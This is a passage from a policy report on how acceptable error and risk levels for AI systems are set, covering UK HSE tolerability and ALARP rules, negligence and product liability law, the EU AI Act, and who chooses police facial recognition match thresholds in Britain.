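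HSE describes the framework as a mixture of approaches. One holds that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and it sets the upper limit on risk. Another compares the costs and benefits of each safety measure, and it guides most decisions below that limit. HSE rejects using cost-benefit comparison alone, partly because it sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. The fraud check on bank accounts had the same problem. But relying only on a rights-based limit may lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.

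Suppose the victims of that fraud check died instead of losing their homes. When everyone ran the same risk, each person's risk of death was 1 in a million a year, which is HSE's lower boundary. When all the victims came from one group, each member's risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the upper boundary. A regulator who looked only at the national average would see 1 in a million in both cases.

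Road deaths give a sense of how much the upper limit would allow. The table uses rounded official figures for 2024.

| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 1,600 | 39,000 |
| Average risk per person | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Deaths if everyone's risk were 1 in 10,000 | 6,700 | 34,000 |
| Deaths if everyone's risk were 1 in a million | 67 | 340 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 400 | 7,000 |
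| Average risk of dying as a pedestrian | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 49,000 |

If driverless cars replaced every driver in Britain, they could kill about four times as many people as drivers do now before the average risk reached HSE's limit. The average risk on American roads already exceeds it. HSE doesn't use the limit to judge ordinary traffic, and most of the dead were drivers or passengers, who at least chose to travel by road. The average risk of being killed as a pedestrian is well below the limit in both countries, so a driverless fleet could kill many times more pedestrians than human drivers do without exceeding it.

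HSE says the limits "rarely bite" because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. Public concern often matters more than the numerical risk. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable line, yet HSE still took firm action against landlords who put tenants at greater risk by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure centres even though the historical risk was low.

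HSE also regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit goes back to Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from a group of industrial plants to be just tolerable after improvements. The technical standard is therefore based partly on a political decision about how much risk one community could tolerate.

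### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is under the limit, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires whoever creates it, whom the regulator, HSE, calls the dutyholder, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

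The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about safety in mines. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and an owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. HSE likewise says a dutyholder must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, a House of Lords case, Lord Jauncey described the burden of proving this as an onus resting on the defendant.

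HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, shows how officials judged whether the cost of a safety measure was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator had to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" If the operator cited cost, the inspector could divide that cost by the value of the harm avoided. HSE assumed that the highest acceptable ratio would be at least 1 and would rise as the risk approached the intolerable limit. It mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, but acknowledged that it was unclear how the ratio should change in between. At the guidance's 2008 value of about £1.65 million for each death avoided, a ratio of 10 would mean spending up to £16.5 million to prevent one death.

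The organisation that creates the risk applies this test first, and inspectors and courts can then disagree with its conclusion. HSE says its tolerability framework is meant to inform its own decisions and is not guidance for dutyholders, who have discretion over which measures to take. In practice, inspectors begin with established good practice, which they expect as a minimum whatever an operator's risk estimates show. That works well for chlorine tanks but would work less well for a new kind of AI system, because nobody has had time to establish good practice for it.

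British politicians are now arguing about who should define these terms for nuclear power. A government-commissioned review recommended that ministers, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year, and to have an expert panel report on tolerability by June. By late September some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment described in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). Moving the decision to ministers would make it easier for voters to hold someone responsible, but would also expose the definition to pressure from a government that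 wants power stations built quickly.

### At least as safe as before

Railway engineers in France use a simpler rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("on the whole at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in service. The developer or operator makes the case, and a safety authority reviews it. France adopted a similar test for automated road transport in 2021. British law instead compares driverless cars with a careful and competent driver.

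The rule is attractive because the public already lives with the old system, so nobody has to decide from scratch how many deaths are acceptable. But people living with a death rate may never have accepted it, which was the objection to Starr's method. The rule also allows a new system to shift risk from one group to another. Suppose an old tram line kills four passengers and one pedestrian per decade, and its replacement would kill one passenger and three pedestrians. The new line passes because total deaths fall from five to four, even though pedestrian deaths triple.

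It is also weaker than the ALARP duty in one respect. An operator that matches the old system complies with the rule, even if a cheap extra sensor would save several more lives. Under ALARP, the operator would have to fit the sensor or show that its cost was grossly disproportionate.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if one happened (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

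B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of that reduction. At the benefits agency with the loose threshold, 71% of flagged claimants are honest, and stopping their payments does each of them £600 of harm. Suppose a caseworker could read each file before payments stop, at a cost of £100, and would clear half of the honest claimants. The check would prevent a wrongful stop in about 35.5% of flagged cases, so P × L is £213. Because this is more than £100, the agency is negligent under the formula if it skips the check. A real claimant could still lose, because British courts are reluctant to make public bodies pay for purely financial harm caused by carelessness.

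The Hand formula is less demanding than the British safety duty. Suppose a robotaxi company could fit a sensor that prevents two pedestrian deaths a year, and everyone agrees to value each death avoided at £2 million. The benefit is £4 million a year. The last column of the table uses the suggested maximum ratio of 10, which HSE intended for risks close to the intolerable limit.

| Yearly cost of sensor | Cost ÷ benefit | Required by Hand formula? | Required if costs may reach 10 times benefits? |
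|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| £6 million | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| £50 million | 12.5 | No | No |

A company that follows the Hand formula would leave out the £6 million sensor and let two people die each year. That may be the right decision if the money would save more lives elsewhere. But the company keeps the £6 million, and the pedestrians get nothing for the extra risk, so there is a decent argument for giving their safety more weight than the formula does.

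Judges and juries seldom calculate anything this precisely, and English judges have not always considered the cost of precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls into the road about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords found the risk too small to make the club negligent. Lord Reid added that the difficulty of preventing such accidents should not matter, and that a club should not play at a ground where it could not avoid creating a substantial risk to people outside. By that reasoning, a company could not defend a substantial risk to pedestrians by showing that the sensor was expensive.

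A court considers all this after someone has been hurt and has sued. Until then, the company makes its own estimate of B, P and L. It has a reason to leave out of L any losses it doesn't expect to pay for, such as those of victims who never learn that software was involved.

### Liability to bystanders

Negligence law requires victims to prove carelessness, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how the machine that hit them works. Strict product liability removes that requirement by making manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1963, but the early cases concerned people who had bought or used the product.

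The California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). A car had crossed the road and hit another vehicle, allegedly because part of its drive shaft had come loose. The court ruled that the people in the other vehicle could also sue the manufacturer and the dealer. It reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. This reasoning is close to the test used earlier in this report to distinguish bystanders from users, which was whether they could refuse the risk.

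A victim still has to show that the product was defective, and AI errors don't fit that concept well. A loose drive shaft is defective because it departs from the design, but a pedestrian detector that misses one person in a million may be working exactly as its developer intended. Many American courts would then ask whether the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design, and weigh its cost against the injuries it would have prevented. They would again be applying a version of the Hand formula, even though the developer's carelessness is officially irrelevant.

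The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after release. Courts may order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

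These changes should help a cyclist hit by a driverless car. They do little for many other bystanders, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a claimant whose rent money stops or a baker whose page disappears. A teenager handcuffed by police because of a crisp packet could claim only if the experience left him with a medically recognised psychological condition.

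### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk", including many that police forces and benefits agencies use. But it sets no numerical limit on these systems' errors.

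Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its foreseeable risks, evaluate them and take measures against them. The remaining risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but the phrase doesn't specify who makes that judgment. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, which the provider chooses in advance.

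Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The provider of the benefits agency's fraud model could truthfully declare that the loose setting is 97.8% accurate without disclosing that 71% of the flagged claimants are honest. The instructions go to the deployer, so the claimants may never see them.

Under Article 27, public bodies and certain other deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) list what this assessment involves, including the specific risks to the groups affected and the arrangements for complaints. They observe that lawmakers struggle to turn broad principles into precise technical rules, so developers and deployers have to weigh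 rights against other interests. Many companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to do this.

Legal scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Schuett (2024), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, treats Article 9 as a set of duties for providers and interprets them partly to help the people writing technical standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, are more worried about legitimacy. They consider an early draft's requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, and prefer a standard of reasonableness that borrows from negligence law. But they argue that judgements about acceptability depend on values, and therefore need detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, as well as real input from the people affected.

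Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that without such guidance, a company could engage in "risk hacking", which means picking whichever way of measuring risk makes its system look safest. For example, it could report the risk per conversation instead of per year. If a chatbot seriously harms someone in one of every 10 million conversations, the risk per conversation is tiny. But if people have 240 million conversations with it in a year, the company should expect about 24 victims. Both measures fit the Act's definition of risk.

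Another trick is to collect little data. Some statisticians would assign zero probability to a harm that has never been recorded, so a company that keeps few records may find very little risk. The earlier rule of thumb about injury-free miles shows the flaw in this. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make selective measurement harder to hide.

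Severity is harder to measure. When the European Commission assessed the impact of the proposed Act, it said it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do, and Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. They suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of giving them a monetary value, and considering probability only afterwards. They read the Act as already doing this in places. It bans most live facial recognition by police in public spaces because of how seriously the practice interferes with people's rights, regardless of how often the system would be wrong.

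Overall, they interpret a risk as acceptable once regulators have balanced it against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation on companies and public bodies. This resembles the ALARP test, but it does not require costs to be grossly disproportionate before a company can refuse a precaution. However, they hold that harm to the core of a fundamental right always outweighs a system's purpose, which works much like HSE's upper limit. A court would still have to decide where that core begins.

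The paper shows that risk hacking is possible but doesn't present evidence that companies have done it. They have not had much reason to, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 9, 15 and 27, will now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

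One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. If those standards include error rates or methods for setting them, the standards committees will have made much of the decision that Article 9 leaves open. Until December 2027, a European benefits agency can run a fraud model without anyone judging its residual risk under the Act, although data protection and equality law still apply.

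### Organisations that set their own limits

The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST says the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, but that organisations should safely stop developing or using a system if its risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. Otherwise, each organisation sets its own tolerance within applicable laws and industry rules.

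NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" to achieve its objectives. That definition makes much more sense for a bank deciding how many of its own loans may go bad than for a benefits agency, where honest claimants bear most of the risk of being wrongly flagged.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have similar freedom in Europe, though a regulator supervises them. Their duties under the AI Act have applied since August 2025, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice published that year. Under the code, each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether its model's "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks, are acceptable. It must justify the criteria, define levels of risk, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Digital Services Act likewise requires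 the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their own services.

The company has to give its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it. The Office's full enforcement role was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the delay to the high-risk duties did not affect this. But the Office needs evidence to dispute a company's conclusion, and EU law limits how much testing it can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), some of whose contributors work at the Office, explains that the Office can require a test only if it would provide useful information about the risk, no less burdensome test would be equally informative, and the burden would not clearly outweigh the benefit.

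Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest gives the model strong hints. If the model fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the regulator may not need to require further testing. If it succeeds, the regulator could require one of the more realistic and expensive tests. They accept that deciding when to stop testing takes normative judgement as well as science. That decision matters to the hospital patient whose records an AI agent might expose, because a company can reject a risk only if its tests are good enough to find it.

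## Facial recognition: who chooses the match threshold

Few regulators specify an acceptable error rate, so whoever sets up the system usually chooses it. In police facial recognition, the most important setting is the match threshold, and enough public records exist to trace who has chosen it, from the developer who sets the default to the officer in the street.

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passersby and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, police search a database of photographs for faces similar to one in a picture from a crime, such as a still from a doorbell camera. A false live alert may bring an officer over to an innocent person within a minute. A false retrospective match shows an investigator an innocent person's photograph, and the person pictured may never hear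 about it.

### A developer's default

Amazon's Rekognition, an image analysis service that customers rent online, came with a default match threshold of 80%. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The ACLU left the default in place, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, to arrest photographs.

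Amazon objected that an 80% match threshold was fine for recognising hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people, and said it advised police to use at least 95%. Within days it was recommending 99%. It also ran a similar comparison at 99%, against a much larger set of faces, and reported no false matches.

This was a fair criticism of the ACLU's test, but Amazon's advice didn't bind anyone. A police force could run the service at 80% by leaving the default setting unchanged. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set or use a threshold at all. Its deputies saw the five most similar faces for each search, however weak the resemblance. Such a search returns five candidates even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in 2020.

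### One false alert per thousand people

In Britain the police make more of these decisions themselves. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Key performance metrics* (2022), recommends that in most scenarios false alerts should not exceed 1 in 1,000 people scanned. Each force's senior responsible officer, who answers for its use of the cameras, decides what level is acceptable for the force's purposes.

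The College bases its figure on "operational experience to date". It also warns forces and developers against focusing too much on catching everyone on the watchlist, because this could produce more false alerts than they can manage. Both reasons are sensible, but neither depends on how often police may fairly stop an innocent person by mistake.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes enough data to compare its practice with the guideline. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which POST counts 2,067 as correct. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the ten false alerts divided by all faces scanned. The last column of the table shows what the Met could have reported while still meeting the guideline, assuming the same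 number of correct alerts.

| | Actual | At the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3.15 million | 3.15 million |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 2,067 |
| False alerts | 10 | About 3,147 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 60% |

The Met could have made more than 300 times as many mistakes and stayed within the guideline, even though most of its alerts would then have been wrong. A limit this loose does little to restrain a force with good software, much as HSE's upper limit on the risk of death rarely affects a well-run factory.

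The guideline also allows more false alerts on busier streets. On 23 April 2026, cameras outside Tottenham Court Road station scanned about 56,000 faces in six and a half hours. At the guideline's rate of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, officers could have had about 56 false alerts, or one every seven minutes. They had 14 alerts in total and recorded none as false.

A pilot by the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, produced one false alert and no correct ones. It still met the guideline as long as the cameras scanned at least 1,000 people. One alert is far too few to judge the software by, but the pilot inconvenienced someone without finding anyone on the watchlist. The guideline doesn't require a force to show that its cameras find anyone.

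### What the Met's figures leave out

The Metropolitan Police does disclose its threshold. Its deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows a minimum setting of 0.64 at every deployment from January to early September. Over those months the Met confirmed 13 false alerts. The false alert rate was highest in Cricklewood on 3 August, when the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces and one of the six alerts was false. That is 0.028% of the faces scanned, which is still well below the guideline, and 17% of the alerts.

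The log doesn't record how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The College says a force can measure this only by adding volunteers to a test watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting how many the system recognises. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, did this in 2023 with the software the Met uses. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised about 89% of the volunteers. At lower thresholds, it made significantly more false matches for black people than for others.

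The log also has a column for alerts that the Met counts as true but did not confirm, including two of the 14 at Tottenham Court Road. Some rows don't add up. For Streatham on 13 July, the log classifies only four of the six alerts. With 13 false alerts in eight months, a handful of misclassified alerts would noticeably change the rate, although false alerts would still be a tiny share of the faces scanned.

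A correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist. The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, or 46%. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complains that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police also use the cameras to check on people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, so the complaint is about who belongs on a watchlist, and a higher threshold would not address it.

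### Who the cameras wrongly flagged

Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. By a standard test, eight out of ten would be surprising unless black people made up at least about 44% of the faces scanned. In the 2021 census they made up 13.5% of Londoners, but the share may be much higher in the crime hotspots where the Met mainly sends its cameras. The Met presumably has no exact count, because it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match. Ten cases are also too few to rule out bias. The Met says it will keep the matter under review.

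After these ten alerts, officers did not stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody. Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, had a worse experience in February 2024, before the period these figures cover. Cameras near London Bridge matched him to a photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Wilding and Boffey report that he says they held him for 30 minutes.

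According to the legal blog Inforrm, Thompson's brother was on the watchlist while on bail for allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. The system had therefore led police to stop the alleged victim instead of the suspect. Close relatives of people on watchlists probably run a higher risk of being misidentified than other passers-by because of the family resemblance, and the average error rate for everyone scanned doesn't show this. A higher threshold would help some of them, but for brothers who look very alike, it might have to be so high that the cameras would miss many of the people police are looking for.

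A police force can also decide that its error rate is too uncertain to keep using facial recognition. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator. Essex paused the cameras before the ICO audited it.

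### The Police National Database reversal

The threshold that British police chiefs raised and then lowered in 2024 controls searches of the Police National Database. Forces use the database to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software returns the faces that score above the threshold. A trained operator then compares them with the picture, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

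In September 2024 police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This significantly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to Council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the next month the Council reversed its decision.

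The public found out more than a year later, in December 2025, when the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, published a more recent NPL test that measured the bias. If the person in a picture isn't in the database, any match the software returns is wrong. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the rate of such false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. According to Wilding and Boffey, at certain settings the software made false matches almost 100 times as often for black women as for white women.

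A single threshold can produce such different error rates because the software may give two strangers from one group a higher similarity score than two strangers from another. This can happen when developers train it on too few faces from some groups. Other systems have the same problem as the British one. *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Police could in principle use a stricter threshold for the groups with more false matches, but they would first have to classify every face by race and sex. Raising the threshold for everyone is simpler, but it gives police fewer leads.

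### What the higher threshold cost

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Because a possible match may be the wrong person, police chiefs needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct to judge the trade-off. Wilding and Boffey's account of the documents doesn't include that figure.

The NPL's rates give some support to the forces that complained. At 5.5%, the highest of the three rates, the software would return false matches in 1,375 of those 25,000 searches, even if none of the people searched for were in the database. That is far fewer than the 10,500 searches that the higher threshold removed, so most of those would have included the right person if the test rates held in real investigations.

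That condition is doubtful, because police often search with blurred stills. Image quality can change the results a great deal. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes Scotland's low match rate to bad custody photographs. The Home Office and the Council also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, so outsiders can't check whether the published rates apply to it. Police could settle much of this by rerunning a few hundred old searches in which they later established who the person was, using both thresholds, and counting the correct and incorrect matches.

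The police have a reasonable case for a low threshold. A retrospective search is meant to be a first step, like a medical screening test, and a wrong candidate does little harm if a trained operator rejects it. A missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with the technology and around fourteen days without it. It also gives the example of Craig Walters, whom police arrested within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He received a life sentence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

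Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of facial recognition, responded to the reversal by asking whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time. No wrongful arrests have been reported, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024.

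The Council's decision process is harder to defend than the threshold itself. The Council heard from the police forces that wanted more leads, but neither the people in the groups with more false matches nor the privacy regulator, the ICO, knew there was a decision to make. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies, and called this disappointing. An outside body that knew of the plan to lower the threshold could at least have asked how many of the missing leads were real.

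The Home Office has since chosen a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. In 2025 it expected forces to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but it now says they can roll it out from 2027. In its summary of the 2025 tests, the Home Office says the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Someone will still have to choose one of those settings and keep it, even if forces complain again about losing leads.

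### Whether human review catches the mistakes

The argument for a low threshold depends on people noticing when the software is wrong. When the Home Office published the bias findings, it said that manual safeguards had always been in place and that police treated search results as intelligence rather than evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the technology.

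UK police inspectors reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) on 11 November 2026 and found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes this and other findings. Some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results, which led to "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

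Mistakes could also arise earlier in the process. Some users uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them remain exposed to false matches.

These findings undermine the Home Office's assurance, though they don't show how often review fails. "Some investigators" could mean a few in every force or a large minority. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. The rate at which operators and investigators together let a wrong match through is unknown, but if it were one in every thousand of those searches, about 216 searches a year would put an innocent person under suspicion. Finding the true rate would require careful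 records, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complains that police are not logging their use of the searches.

Human review can also make a low threshold riskier if each officer relies on someone else to check the match. The operator may pass on a doubtful match, expecting the investigator to look for other evidence, while the investigator treats the operator's confirmation as an identification. Fussey said that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement, and that the report gives examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the Council, said police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

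The same inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to check images against available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). It had good reason to, since an unsearched image may mean an unsolved crime. But more searches produce more false matches even if the error rate stays the same, and more work for reviewers.

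### What the High Court decided

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on live facial recognition and lost in April 2026. The dispute was about how much freedom the policy gives individual officers, according to the High Court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

Human rights law requires that any interference with privacy, expression or assembly follow rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges rejected Thompson and Carlo's argument that the Met's policy let officers use the cameras across much of London. The policy allows cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, such as at major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that someone on the watchlist will appear. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires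 senior officers to authorise each deployment.

According to Inforrm, the Met identifies hotspots by dividing London into small hexagons, scoring each using three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top quarter of each local command area. The Met also relies on "operational experience". The claimants thought this too subjective, but the judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, rather than an officer's hunch.

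The court did not decide whether the cameras make too many mistakes. Judges in this kind of case ask whether a public body has acted within its powers, and these judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider the effects of their decisions on different groups. The judges were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful, but they heard little argument on the point. They declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras, a question they regarded as speculative.

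Courts can examine bias when claimants raise it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased. A later claimant could therefore still challenge a force's error rates, despite Thompson and Carlo's defeat. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

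The judgment protects passers-by from one kind of arbitrary power, because an officer can't set up the cameras on a whim. But the Met itself sets the rules that constrain the officer. A police force can follow clear rules about where it puts its cameras and still decide for itself how many false alerts to tolerate.

### What the planned law would change

On 4 November 2026 the government announced it would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the plan. A statute would require police use to be intelligence-led and proportionate. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using it. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and private businesses, including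 shops, would have a separate code.

The ICO already supervises how police forces handle personal data. In August 2026, after audits of five forces, it urged police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). The new watchdog would focus on biometrics and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, and the law would cover other public bodies as well as the police.

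The announcement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or who will set one. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who will determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of individual applications, what the tests of necessity and proportionality will look like, and whether the new body will have enough resources.

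The code could turn the 1 in 1,000 guideline into a legal limit, which would change almost nothing for the Met. A more useful rule would make forces publish their thresholds and explain any reduction to the watchdog before it takes effect. Under that rule, the Council could still have lowered its threshold in October 2024, but it would have had to show what the extra leads were worth and who would bear the extra false matches. Testing for bias wouldn't be enough without such a rule, because the bias depends partly on the threshold police choose after the test.

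The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans. It cites 173 arrests from fixed cameras that the Met tried out in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence, since crime can fall for other reasons and the announcement gives no comparison with similar areas. If the Met scanned three times as many faces at its 2024–25 error rate, it would produce about 30 false alerts a year. The current number of errors from live cameras is therefore less of a worry than how few rules would stop a force from accepting many more.

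### Facial recognition in shops

Shops have fewer checks on their choices than police forces do. A retailer typically decides who goes on its watchlist, sets or accepts the threshold, and tells staff how to respond. It keeps any savings from reduced theft, while shoppers bear the embarrassment of false accusations. William Page, a legal scholar at Birmingham, argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private users should meet the same standards for live recognition in public spaces.

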